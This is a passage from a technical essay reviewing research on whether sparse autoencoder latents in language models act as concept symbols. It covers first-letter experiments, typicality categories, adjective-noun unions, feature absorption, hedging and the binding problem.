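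Sets of latents seem more useful for concepts absent from the autoencoder's training data. Zhang and colleagues removed the tench images, retrained, and then searched for latents that matched tench. With TopK, a single latent had scored 0.98 when tench was in the training data, and the best combination scored 0.80 when it was not. For ReLU the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74, mostly because the conjunction missed tench images. It found only 61% of them, though 94% of the images it picked out were tench. Latents learned from other classes can therefore jointly pick out much of a new one. Tench is a favourable case, though, because it is the easiest of the ten classes to separate with one flat boundary in the original vectors.

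All these scores depend on labels to choose the latents, and the set that best fits one concept may fit another concept even better. A second synthetic experiment, with 12 partly overlapping clusters, tested which concept best described the conjunction chosen for each concept. For some clusters, the shared latents were also on for the whole of another cluster. In over 80% of those cases, the best description was a different concept from the original one. The shared latents also suggested a hierarchy in which outer clusters fell under inner ones, although the labels contained no hierarchy and this one came from the clusters' positions in the plane.

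### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Labels based on spelling are almost indisputable, more so than star ratings or labels for photographs. Zhang and colleagues took the 168,964 tokens made up only of English letters from the vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and labelled each with its first letter. They fed every token to the model after two example lines of the form "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation after layer 12. They then encoded these activations with 36 existing ReLU and TopK autoencoders, which had roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 between 18 and 694. A linear classifier trained directly on the activations named the first letter correctly 95.8% of the time, so the activations do contain this information.

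In formal concept analysis, the symbol for a letter would be the conjunction of all the latents that are on for every one of its tokens. Even with this requirement relaxed to at least 70% of the tokens, the conjunction contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens for 84% of letters in TopK autoencoders and 99% in ReLU autoencoders. Different latents miss different tokens, and the conjunction excludes every token that any of them misses.

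They therefore represented each concept by one latent, the most selective of those active on at least 70% of the concept's instances, and called the set of tokens that activate this latent the concept's *node*. The main results are about single latents, and sets of latents appear mainly as intersections of two. This is easy to miss because the study uses lattice terms throughout.

Single latents matched a letter in only 5% of the 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter (9% for TopK, 2% for ReLU), where a match means that at least 70% of the node's tokens also belong to the letter. In the most common case, the node contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large as the letter's own set. For example, the node for *b* also contained "getBean" and "listBox". Tokens with the letter in second place were much more likely to be in a node than tokens with the letter in neither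 of the first two places, so the latents appear to respond to something like "this letter near the start". Choosing the latent with the best F1 score instead of the most selective one left the match rate at 5%.

Human concepts of spelling are also nested, since every token that starts with *st* starts with *s*. To test whether the nodes preserve this nesting, Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,628 concepts, including prefixes, capitalisation and word lists such as the days of the week. This gave 58,104 nested pairs across the 36 autoencoders. Only 0.8% of the pairs had nodes nested in the same way. In 39%, both concepts had effectively the same node, and in 29% neither node contained the other. Most of the rest had no usable node for the larger concept.

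Sometimes neither the node for a prefix nor the node for its first letter contains the other. In one autoencoder, for example, the node for the prefix *tw* is the latent for *w*, because "*w* near the start" covers *tw* and is more selective than the latent for *t*. Chance doesn't explain this, since neither node contained the other for 27% of the real prefixes, but for only 1.4% of random, equal-sized subsets of the same letter. The days of the week and similar word lists had their own latents, but these too mostly lay outside the latent for the broader group, such as "time".

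As a set, the latents for "first letter t" and "second letter w" do not reliably stand for the prefix *tw*. Across 11,484 such cases, the intersection of the two nodes had a median F1 score of 0.03, and even a conjunction of several latents chosen to fit the prefix passed 0.7 only 1.3% of the time. If both latents really mean "near the start", their intersection does not record which letter comes first. Intersections worked better for tokens with a leading space and a capital letter. An intersection of two latents passed an F1 score of 0.7 in 36% of the autoencoders, while no single latent did in any of them.

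### Intersections that nobody asked for

The same lattice matches human concepts better when researchers start from the latents and look for what they mean. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, they showed the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 some tokens from the intersection and some from outside it, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words for telling the two groups apart. The model then applied the rule to new tokens without seeing anything else. The rule reached an F1 score above 0.7 for 37 of the 120 pairs (31%). Almost none of these intersections coincided with an existing latent.

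Some of the intersections are predictable. For example, a latent for ancient peoples and places, such as "Mesopotamia", overlaps with a latent for words meaning old or outdated, such as "archaic", on words like "fossil" and "antiquity". The language model classified 14 of the 37 intersections as straightforward conjunctions like this one and 16 as capturing only part of what the two latents shared. The other seven were new, meaning that the model could not identify anything in common between the two latents beforehand. In one of these, a latent for forms of "add" and a latent for verbs of arranging and sorting overlap on verbs for adding, inserting and deleting. The rule for this intersection scored 0.94.

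These examples are the best evidence in the study that a set can have a meaning its members lack. They are a selected sample, since the pairs had to be on together unusually often. Even so, six of the 120 intersections had no pattern that the model could describe, including some from latents that were on together 18 times as often as chance. The rules were also usually broader than the sets. When the researchers applied the 37 good rules more widely, an average of 73% of the tokens in an intersection satisfied its rule, but the intersection contained only 41% of the tokens that satisfied the rule. The set for "add, insert, delete" is a reliable sign of such a verb, but we may not be able to infer much from its absence.

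Starting from the latents and looking for matching human concepts also recovered some hierarchy. One latent was counted as nested in another if most of the tokens that activated it also activated the other. When the outer latent was active on under 1% of tokens, 70% of nested pairs were a recognisable kind and subkind, as with latents for Reuters and CNN nested in one for news media. However, 87% of nested latents were nested in a very broad latent, and 3% of those pairs were a recognisable kind and subkind.

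The study covers isolated tokens in one task. The researchers set the thresholds by hand and added several analyses after seeing the first results. I trust the broad pattern more than any particular percentage.

### Comparing whole active sets

Bolik and colleagues asked instead whether things that people group together have similar active sets overall. Their experiment follows the design of *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani and colleagues, 2026), which found that language models roughly reproduce human categories but not people's sense of which members are typical. People say, for example, that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Bolik and colleagues replaced that paper's cosine similarity between dense vectors with the Jaccard similarity between active sets.

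The data come from 1970s psychology experiments by Eleanor Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, and consist of categories, their members and people's ratings of how typical each member is. To compare active sets with these categories, the researchers put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and counted only the word's own tokens towards its active set. They grouped all the members by similarity into as many clusters as there are human categories. They scored the clusters by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when the clusters match the categories exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

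The table gives each model's score at its best layer. The Gemma 3 models had six autoencoders each that differed in size and sparsity, so the last column gives a range.

| Model | Cosine of dense vectors | Jaccard of active sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391–0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367–0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357–0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
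| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

For the three largest Gemma models, the best autoencoder does slightly better than the cosine, but it was chosen from six attempts, compared with one for the cosine. For GPT-2 and Llama, the active sets are clearly worse. Overall, active sets contain a good deal of information about human categories, but usually somewhat less than the vectors they came from.

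Active sets contain almost no information about typicality. For each category, Bolik and colleagues ranked the members by how similar their active sets were to that of the category's name, then compared this ranking with the human one. The rank correlations scattered around zero for most categories, in every model and at every level of sparsity. The correlations for dense vectors were also weak and scattered around zero, so discarding activation strengths can't be the main reason active sets fail to match human typicality rankings. The active-set rankings agreed much better with the cosine rankings from the same layer than with the human rankings.

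The test may also depend on information that we have no reason to expect in the activations. It treats a robin as a typical bird if the word "robin" produces an active set like that of the word "bird". But "robin" is also a person's name, and people may judge typicality from what robins look like and how often they see them. Jaccard similarity also depends on the sizes of the sets, and a word made of several tokens can have a larger set because it gets the union of several active sets. If one word has 60 active latents and another has 120, their similarity can't exceed 0.5, however closely related the words are.

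Bolik and colleagues found a more encouraging result in ordinary text. They sampled 30,000 snippets from the Pile, a large collection of texts for training language models, and cut each to 100 characters. To compare two snippets, they matched each token in one to the token in the other that shared the most active latents with it, then averaged the number shared. They then picked a snippet and looked at its neighbours, the snippets that shared an average of at least 25 latents per token with it.

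The neighbourhoods make sense, but what unites the texts differs from one to the next. One contains news about political meetings and conferences, another reports about Donald Trump, a third arithmetic exercises, and a fourth the openings of encyclopedia pages that list the meanings of an ambiguous name. The fourth includes a Spanish film title, an airport code and a frog, which are related only because they appear on the same kind of page. The overlap is highest on the names themselves rather than on the phrase "may refer to" that all the openings share. Active sets evidently reflect the kind of text as well as its subject. The researchers describe their examples as randomly drawn, but they named the groups by reading them, and they did not count how many groups made sense or compare them with groups based on cosine similarity.

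### Latents that are on much of the time

Some of this overlap may have little to do with concepts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that are on for more than 10% of all tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, some of them track a token's distance from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context, and others depend on its part of speech or on the model's uncertainty about the next token. Many of these dense latents come in nearly opposite pairs, like the latents in the autoencoder worked by hand earlier.

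Suppose there are ten such pairs, and exactly one latent in each pair is always on, each half the time. Two unrelated words will then share five of these latents on average. Suppose every word also has twenty active latents that concern its meaning. If "robin" and "penguin" share three of these and agree on five pairs, their Jaccard similarity is 8/52, or 0.15. If "robin" and "hammer" share none of the meaning latents but agree on nine pairs, their similarity is 9/51, or 0.18, which is higher than that of "robin" and "penguin".

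Latents that are active for every input distort the results less. They raise all the similarities but don't change their order if the active sets are the same size. In the typicality experiment, every word appears at the same place in the same sentence, so latents for position should mostly have only this effect. The snippets aren't matched in this way, and their score counts shared latents without discounting common ones. Bolik and colleagues counted every active latent in both experiments, so we don't know how much of the overlap came from common latents.

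Frequent latents seem to reflect something in the model's activations rather than just noise. When Sun and colleagues removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, far fewer frequent latents appeared than when they removed the directions of an equal number of rarer ones. Leaving frequent latents out of the symbol therefore excludes information about position or part of speech, which is reasonable for "bird" but wrong for "start of a sentence".

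A milder remedy is to raise the threshold for counting a latent as active. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, count a latent as active only when its value exceeds its own average on the training data. This would drop weak activations of common latents, but it would also bring some information about activation strength back into the definition of the set.

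### Whether to blame the sets or the labels

When an active set does not match a human label, one can always say that the set represents a different concept. Zhang and colleagues are sympathetic to this view and cite an argument by John Hewitt and others that machines have concepts that people have no words for. That may well be true, but if any group of inputs counts as a concept, no experiment could show that an active set fails to represent one.

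The excuse needs independent support, such as another description that fits the set better and also works on inputs not used to write it. "Verbs for adding, inserting and deleting" has this support, but "the letter near the start" has much less. A rule for the *b* node scored 0.93 on a small balanced sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Simple descriptions of the nodes that were larger than their letters did about as badly. These latents are close to a human concept and may be close to a second one, but no one has found a description that fits them well.

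Filus and Pokuciński score a latent without human labels, using the average Jaccard similarity between the active sets of the images that activate it. For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, this score mostly agreed well with an existing measure of how similar those images are. Yet a latent that responded perfectly to the colour red would score poorly, because red things have little else in common. Latents that are active on many images would also raise the scores of all the others. The score measures how consistently latents activate together, which they could do without matching anything a person would recognise.

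Whether a mismatch is evidence against the latents depends on the case. For first letters, it is evidence against both the latents and the conjunctions built from them, because the labels are beyond dispute and a linear classifier can recover them from the same activations. The Imagenette results suggest the same. A linear classifier scored about 0.998 on the images it was trained on, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 with TopK and 0.752 with ReLU, although the comparison favours the classifier, which made far more use of the labels. The typicality result isn't evidence against either in particular, since the dense vectors fail as well.

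The evidence that models have concepts beyond human vocabulary is weaker than talk of machine concepts suggests. Even the seven new intersections have plain English descriptions, because the method accepts only intersections that can be described this way. They show that people had not thought to list these concepts in advance. An intersection that matched a concept human words can't describe would have no describable pattern, and this test couldn't distinguish it from a meaningless overlap.

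## Whether active sets combine as concepts do

A symbol should also combine with others in a regular way, and the natural rule for active sets is union. Bolik and colleagues state this as a hypothesis about descriptions. If an adjective is compatible with a noun, the active set for the phrase should be close to the noun's set plus the adjective's:

S(yellow shovel) ≈ S(shovel) ∪ S(yellow)

The phrase should therefore lose few latents from either set and gain few from outside them.

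Whether active sets combine as concepts do is an empirical question. In formal concept analysis, requiring the latents for "yellow" and the latents for "shovel" together always picks out the inputs that activate both sets. But a sentence about a yellow shovel is among those inputs only if the latents for "shovel" stay active when "yellow" is added. Active sets also cannot combine this way for every adjective, since a fake gun is not a gun. Bolik and colleagues mostly used adjectives for colour, size and condition, which avoids the worst cases.

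A TopK autoencoder that already uses all *k* places cannot satisfy the rule, as Bolik and colleagues point out. Suppose *k* is 32 and "shovel" has 32 active latents. If "yellow" brings in eight new ones, eight old ones have to go off. The noun loses a quarter of its set even if the activation for the phrase is exactly the sum of the activations for the two words. (If fewer than *k* latents have positive scores, there are free places and the problem doesn't arise.)

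### A toy model in which unions mostly hold

Bolik and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial activations constructed as sums of features. They placed between 10 and 100 feature directions in a 50-dimensional space, as close to perpendicular to each other as they could make them. In the training data, each feature was present independently with probability 0.2, and each activation was the sum of the directions present. They trained ReLU autoencoders with 8 to 100 latents on 15 million of these activations.

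They then encoded three inputs for each pair of features: the first feature alone, the second alone, and their sum. They compared the active set for the sum (the observed set) with the union of the other two active sets (the expected set). Recall is the share of expected latents that were observed, and precision is the share of observed latents that were expected. If the expected set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the observed set is {1, 2, 4, 5, 9}, recall and precision are both 4/5, and the Jaccard similarity is 4/6.

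The three scores, averaged over all pairs and three training runs, were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0 and were highest for sufficiently wide autoencoders. With ten features and a narrow autoencoder, recall fell while precision stayed near 1, so the combined input failed to activate some expected latents but hardly ever activated unexpected ones. In a larger version with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, the scores were poor when there were far fewer latents than features and rose sharply as the two numbers became comparable. With 5,000 features, some autoencoders did well with fewer latents than features. This is encouraging because researchers usually assume that real autoencoders also have fewer latents than features.

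These scores need careful interpretation, because an autoencoder that activated the same latents for every input would score 1 on all three measures. Bolik and colleagues suspect something similar happened in a variant that used decoder directions from a real autoencoder, where very narrow autoencoders also scored well. The test inputs are also much simpler than the training inputs. They contain one or two features, while a training activation contains 20 on average when there are 100 features in total, and 1,000 when there are 5,000.

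The experiment's biggest limitation is that it assumes the activation for a combination is the sum of the activations for its parts. It shows that an autoencoder can turn such sums into unions of active sets, but it doesn't test whether a language model produces such sums.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

For the test on real models, Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns with five compatible adjectives each, and built phrases of increasing length by adding one adjective at a time. As in their experiment on categories, they used the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the active set on the noun's own tokens only. A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so the adjectives can affect the activation at the noun. The *lost-latent rate* is the share of latents active for the bare noun that are inactive for the longer phrase:

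lost-latent rate = |S(noun) \ S(adjectives + noun)| / |S(noun)|

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. If the two sets are the same size, a loss of 20% means a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, and 60% means 0.25. The rate was lower in early layers, and with one adjective it levelled off at around 50% in deeper layers. It rose by roughly 20 percentage points between the first adjective and the fifth, with most of the rise coming from the earlier adjectives. In comparisons between each phrase and the one just before it, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

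The damage this does depends on how the symbol is defined. Suppose each latent for "shovel" stays on with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A conjunction of three such latents then stays active only 22% of the time, while a tolerant match that needs at least five of ten stays active 83% of the time. Real latents don't turn off independently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The lost-latent rate tests only half of the union hypothesis. It measures whether the noun's latents stay active, but not whether the adjective's latents also become active at the noun or how many unrelated latents do.

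It also counts every latent that is active on the noun, and not all of these have to do with shovels. A latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" should turn off when "yellow" comes between them, so losing it is not evidence about whether "shovel" and "yellow" combine. This could also explain why the first adjective has the largest effect, since it is the one that separates the noun from the article. Bolik and colleagues similarly suggest that going from a bare noun to a described one is a larger change than adding another adjective.

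Bolik and colleagues report no control with equally long insertions that describe nothing, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from adding a property and how much would follow from any change to the preceding words. For example, "This is, you know, a shovel" moves the noun to a later position but keeps it next to the article, while "This is a, well, shovel" also separates the two. If such insertions caused the same loss, the active set would still be unstable, but the result would no longer be evidence about composition.

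A second useful baseline would be the share of a noun's latents that turn off when an unrelated noun replaces it. If replacing "shovel" with "violin" turned off 90% of the latents for "shovel", a phrase that kept 60% of them would still be clearly recognisable as a shovel. If the swap turned off only 50%, the active set would hardly identify the noun at all.

### Where the lost latents went

Bolik and colleagues also checked whether the lost latents had been active at earlier layers. They applied the autoencoder for the layer where the loss occurred to the activations of all earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, few of the latents lost in early layers had been active before. The share rose to about 60% in the middle layers and then fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share stayed near 40% throughout. In the Gemma models, most of the latents that had been active earlier were active on the noun itself rather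 than only on other words in the phrase.

So the model may have represented a property at the noun in earlier layers but no longer done so at the layer the researchers examined. The check is not conclusive, because it applies an autoencoder to layers it was not trained on. Deeper layers also have more layers below them, so a latent has more chances to have been active at least once.

The researchers then looked at each previously active latent's pre-activation at the noun, in the layer where the loss occurred. They called it near zero if it was within θ of zero, where θ is the latent's own threshold for JumpReLU autoencoders and 0.1 for the others. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% were near zero and only a few were clearly negative. The researchers concluded that the latents had mostly faded from the activation rather than been pushed down.

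This 80% applies only to the latents that went off and had been active earlier. If 40% of a noun's latents go off and 60% of those had been active earlier, the near-zero group is about 19% of the noun's original set.

Results differed for other models. For Mistral 7B, nearly all the lost latents that had been active were clearly negative, and for GPT-2 Small neither group was large. Part of this apparent difference may come from the autoencoders' activation functions. GPT-2's autoencoders use TopK, so a latent can become inactive despite a large positive score, and it then belongs to neither group. Mistral's use ReLU, so an inactive latent cannot have a positive score, and the near-zero group covers only scores from −0.1 to 0.

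### Interference

Interference may explain the losses, since it can lower a latent's pre-activation as well as raise it. Suppose a latent for "shovel" has a pre-activation of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.5, and the direction for "yellow" has a cosine of −0.3 with it. Adding "yellow" at strength 3 lowers the pre-activation by 0.9 to 0.3, so the latent turns off even though the activation has lost nothing about the shovel. The next section covers latents near their thresholds more generally.

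To test whether this could explain the losses, Bolik and colleagues took the activation for a bare noun and added up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions with random weights. They scaled the total to the length of the original activation. In the Gemma models, positive weights produced losses as large as those from real adjectives in some early and middle layers, while negative or mixed weights generally produced little loss. Unlike the losses from real adjectives, the losses from random directions did not grow with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, all three kinds of weights caused heavy losses, although real adjectives affect all the models to a similar degree.

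They conclude that interference may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause. This is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. Adding "yellow" to a sentence probably changes the activation in a few related directions, not in 2,000 random ones whose combined length equals that of the activation. The experiment shows that interference can turn off latents on this scale, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real phrases.

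### Absorption

A specific latent can also activate in place of a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the reward for sparsity.

Suppose one feature is general and another is specific, so that the general one is present whenever the specific one is. If each feature has its own latent, an input with both features activates two latents at strength 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. But if the specific feature's latent has a direction halfway between the two features, it can reconstruct the same input alone at strength √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The general latent must then stay off whenever the specific feature is present. Its encoder can do this with a weight of +1 on the general feature and −1 on the specific one,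 which sum to 0 when both are present.

A pre-activation near zero therefore may not mean that a feature has faded, because two contributions that cancel also give zero. The results from Gemma could be explained equally well by absorption or by the model no longer representing the property.

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model with four features just by making one of them occur only together with another. They also found it in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One latent is active for most tokens that start with *s*, with an F1 score of 0.81, but on the token "short" a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's component along the "starts with *s*" direction is only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as strong on this token, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced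 the model's preference for the correct first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers took out only the latent's component along the "starts with *s*" direction and repeated the test.

If latent *a* stands for "starts with *s*" and latent *b* for "short", the union rule predicts {a, b} for the word "short", whereas the actual set is {b}. The code still contains the first letter, because it is part of *b*'s decoder direction, but the list of active latents does not show it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of red and colour, and extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents absorb a feature together.

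Zhang and colleagues re-examined absorption in their study of first letters and doubt that it mainly involves general and specific concepts. Across 31 autoencoders, they found 7,067 latents that absorbed a letter, and almost none was nested with that letter's latent in either direction. This is partly true by definition, since a latent counts as absorbing only if it is active where the letter's latent is not. More informatively, about half of the tokens that activate the absorbing latents don't start with the letter.

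In one TopK autoencoder, the latent for *s* did not activate on 682 test tokens that start with *s*, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responds to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "estanding" and "isStatic", and only 56% of its tokens start with *s*. The two latents seem to stand for "*s* near the start" and "*st* anywhere". Both descriptions fit "stasis", but only the second latent activates on it. Other absorbing latents stand for a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause".

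This is worse for the union hypothesis than absorption within a hierarchy would be. "Yellow" and "shovel" also overlap, in yellow shovels, without either containing the other. If latents tend to replace each other where their concepts overlap, the union hypothesis will fail for combined concepts like "yellow shovel", which are the cases we need it for.

How often this happens depends heavily on sparsity. The results below are for TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, averaged over the 26 letters. A latent is a "part latent" if at least half of its tokens start with the letter.

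| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the letter's tokens with a part latent on and the letter's latents off | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the letter's latent is on when a part latent is on | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Number of letters for which the letter's latent is on for at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 640, the letter's latent is almost never absent, but it is also active on most tokens of about nine different letters. It stays in the combined set because it is no longer specific to one letter.

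Zhang and colleagues also found that the letter's latent is off in TopK autoencoders because other latents outrank it. At *k* = 20, the letter's latent still had a positive pre-activation on 85–96% of the tokens where only a part latent was on, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. At *k* = 80 and above, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more active latents would not have turned it on.

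Absorption is unlikely to explain most of the loss in the adjective experiment. An autoencoder might have a latent for "snow shovel", but it can hardly have one for every combination of colour, condition and object. More plausibly, an overlapping latent replaces a general one, but no one has checked which latents replace those lost from "shovel".

Bolik and colleagues argue against absorption on other grounds. Their Gemma autoencoders use the Matryoshka design, which is meant to reduce absorption, yet they lose latents in much the same way as the others. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, small groups of latents must reconstruct the activation on their own as well as together with the rest, so a general latent in a small group can't rely on a specific one outside it. However, all the autoencoders without this design belong to other language models, so the comparison changes both the design and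 the language model. Matryoshka training also worsens a different problem.

### Hedging

According to *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a sparse autoencoder with fewer latents than features may have a latent for only one of two correlated features. Training then mixes some of the other feature into that latent, because this lowers the average reconstruction error.

In one of their toy examples, the general feature occurs alone 30% of the time and together with the specific feature 10% of the time. Let the autoencoder have a single latent, with the same direction for encoding and decoding, and let φ be the angle by which that direction leans from the general feature towards the specific one. The average squared error is then

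0.3 · sin²φ + 0.1 · (1 − sin 2φ)

If the latent matches the general feature exactly, φ is 0 and the error is 0.100. The error is lowest, about 0.070, at an angle of about 17 degrees, so the latent that gives the best reconstruction does not match the concept exactly.

If two features occur together less often than chance, training mixes a negative amount of the second into the latent for the first. A latent for "shovel" that contains a little "not pink" will have a lower score for a pink shovel and may not activate. Hedging of this kind should therefore make unusual combinations lose more of the union's latents than common ones such as "rusty shovel" do. Bolik and colleagues average over their phrases, so their results don't test this prediction.

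To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. The old directions moved most in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer and much less in wider ones, though the movement was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose component along this new direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mostly to link style sheets.

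The small groups in a Matryoshka autoencoder behave like narrow autoencoders, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues describe this as trading absorption for hedging. In a toy model, they made the two effects almost cancel by adjusting the weight given to the small group, but they show that a single weight can't always do this. Similar losses in Matryoshka and ordinary autoencoders therefore don't rule out absorption as a cause in the ordinary ones, since hedging may have replaced it in the Matryoshka ones.

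The same problem affects comparisons of width. Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar trends for Gemma autoencoders with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Hedging should decrease with width and absorption should increase, so similar losses could mean that neither matters much or that one offsets the other. Bolik and colleagues also suggest that hedging explains why narrow autoencoders lose latents in their toy model. That seems doubtful, because the features in that model are independent. With two independent features and one latent, Chanin and colleagues found mixing only in the decoder's constant, not in the latent itself.

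### When the model's own representation changes

The remaining explanation is that the autoencoder is accurate, and the activation for "shovel" after "yellow" contains less of what it contains without "yellow". A language model doesn't need to keep a full description of a shovel at every layer. Its activation at the noun also has to help predict the next word, and different words are likely after "This is a rusty old yellow shovel" than after "This is a shovel".

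The pattern of losses fits this explanation fairly well. The losses are smallest in the early layers, which researchers associate with the identity of words, and grow as the model takes in more context. Many of the lost latents were active on the noun at an earlier layer. In an automatic test, descriptions written by a language model predicted the activity of the lost latents slightly less well than that of the surviving ones. That could be because the lost latents depend more on context, but the difference was mostly within the margin of error.

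Checking whether the property is still present in the activation can separate this explanation from absorption. Chanin and colleagues did this for first letters, counting a missing latent as absorbed only if a linear classifier could still detect the letter from the activation. Zhang and colleagues used a similar check and found that only 19% of the tokens a letter's latent missed were cases of absorption. Many of the missed tokens were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs, whose first letter the model itself represents only weakly.

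The adjective experiment has no equivalent of this classifier. If a classifier trained to recognise shovels still worked on "yellow shovel" while the latents for "shovel" were off, the autoencoder would be at fault. If the classifier also failed, the union hypothesis would be wrong about the model itself. Until someone runs this test, a change in the model's representation seems the most likely main cause, with absorption and interference contributing unknown amounts.

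### Combining latents chosen for each part

Instead of comparing whole active sets, one can choose a latent for each part and ask whether the two together pick out the combination.

Some results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that latents can combine as concepts do when each latent tracks its own concept well. They combined the latent for a first letter with the latent for a leading space and measured how well the pair identified tokens with both properties. In four of the five autoencoders examined in detail, the pair had an average F1 score between 0.53 and 0.71, compared with 0.31 to 0.47 for the best single latent. In the fifth, which had an L0 of 640, both scores were below 0.25.

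When they paired letters with either a leading space or a capital across all 36 autoencoders, only 7% of the pairs scored above 0.7. A pair's score depended almost entirely on its weaker member, with a rank correlation of 0.97. These failures are therefore stronger evidence that single latents match letters badly than that combining them is a problem. Combining probably also works better here because a first letter and a leading space are independent facts about a token's spelling, while an adjective and a noun interact more.

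### Which adjective goes with which noun

Even if every union held perfectly, a set would still leave out part of the meaning. Compare "a yellow shovel and a red bucket" with "a red shovel and a yellow bucket". If each word contributes its own latents, both phrases have the same union:

{yellow, shovel, red, bucket}

The set records which properties are present but not which object has which property, which is known as the binding problem. The problem also affects roles, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the same union of latents. It affects number too, since a second yellow shovel adds nothing to the set. The latents for *t* and *w* may be a real case of the binding problem, since together they seem to leave out the order of the letters.

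Recording how strongly each latent activates would not by itself distinguish the two phrases with the bucket and the shovel. If activations simply add up, the phrases have the same sum as well as the same set of active latents.

One solution is to have latents for combinations, such as one for "yellow shovel" and another for "red bucket". But 1,000 adjectives and 10,000 nouns would need ten million latents for the pairs alone. Such latents could also break the union rule, because once "yellow shovel" has its own latent, the code is sparser if the latents for "yellow" and "shovel" stay off. Chanin and colleagues cite work by Till on a related problem, where an autoencoder has a latent for "red triangle" even though the underlying features are only "red" and "triangle". An autoencoder trained for sparsity may therefore record a binding but lose the latents that show what the combination has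 in common with its parts.

Another solution is to keep a separate active set for each token. A language model has a separate activation for each token, so the latents for "yellow" could be on at "shovel" and those for "red" at "bucket". Each token would then hold its own pattern, as each register does in Lizée's machine. The binding disappears only if the tokens' sets are merged into one, as Bolik and colleagues do for inputs with several tokens. But this solution would make the symbol for the phrase a sequence of active sets rather than a single set. It would also need evidence that the adjective's latents turn on at the right noun, and the adjective experiment measured only which latents turned off there.

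Keeping the sets apart doesn't help when one activation has to represent a whole scene, as with the single vector an image model may produce for a picture. The activation then has to differ between the two arrangements, and some latent has to respond to the difference. Bolik and colleagues point to a 2024 survey by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas of ways neural networks might represent relations. If a network does so by transforming the vector for "yellow" according to the object it belongs to, "yellow" could activate different latents on a shovel than on a bucket. The two scenes would then have different active sets, but no fixed set of latents would stand for "yellow" in both.

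## What happens when a latent crosses its threshold

A small change to an activation can turn a latent off, as when "yellow" pushed a latent for "shovel" below its threshold in the earlier example of interference. How much this matters depends on how close activations usually are to the thresholds.

### The distance to a boundary

Write eᵢ for latent *i*'s row of encoder weights, so that its pre-activation is pᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ. If the activation moves by a vector δ, the score changes by eᵢ · δ. For a δ of given length, the change is largest when δ points along eᵢ, and it then equals the length of δ times ‖eᵢ‖, the length of eᵢ. A ReLU latent crosses when its score reaches zero, so the shortest move that takes it there has length

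marginᵢ = |pᵢ| / ‖eᵢ‖

For JumpReLU, the boundary is at θᵢ instead of zero, so the margin is |pᵢ − θᵢ| / ‖eᵢ‖. Dividing by ‖eᵢ‖ makes the margin, like the active set, independent of how each latent is scaled.

The margin of the whole active set is the smallest margin of any latent, whether on or off. In the earlier six-latent example, every threshold was 0.5, and the activation (2.0, 1.5, 0.2) had the active set {1, 2}. The margins of latents 1 to 6 are 1.5, 1.0, 0.3, 2.5, 2.0 and 0.7. Latent 3 has the smallest margin and is off, so the most likely change is that the set gains a latent. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents has that many margins for each input, and the smallest will usually be tiny even if most latents are far from their thresholds.

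TopK has no fixed boundary. A selected latent *i* and a rejected latent *j* trade places when their scores are equal, and the shortest move that makes them equal has length

(pᵢ − pⱼ) / ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

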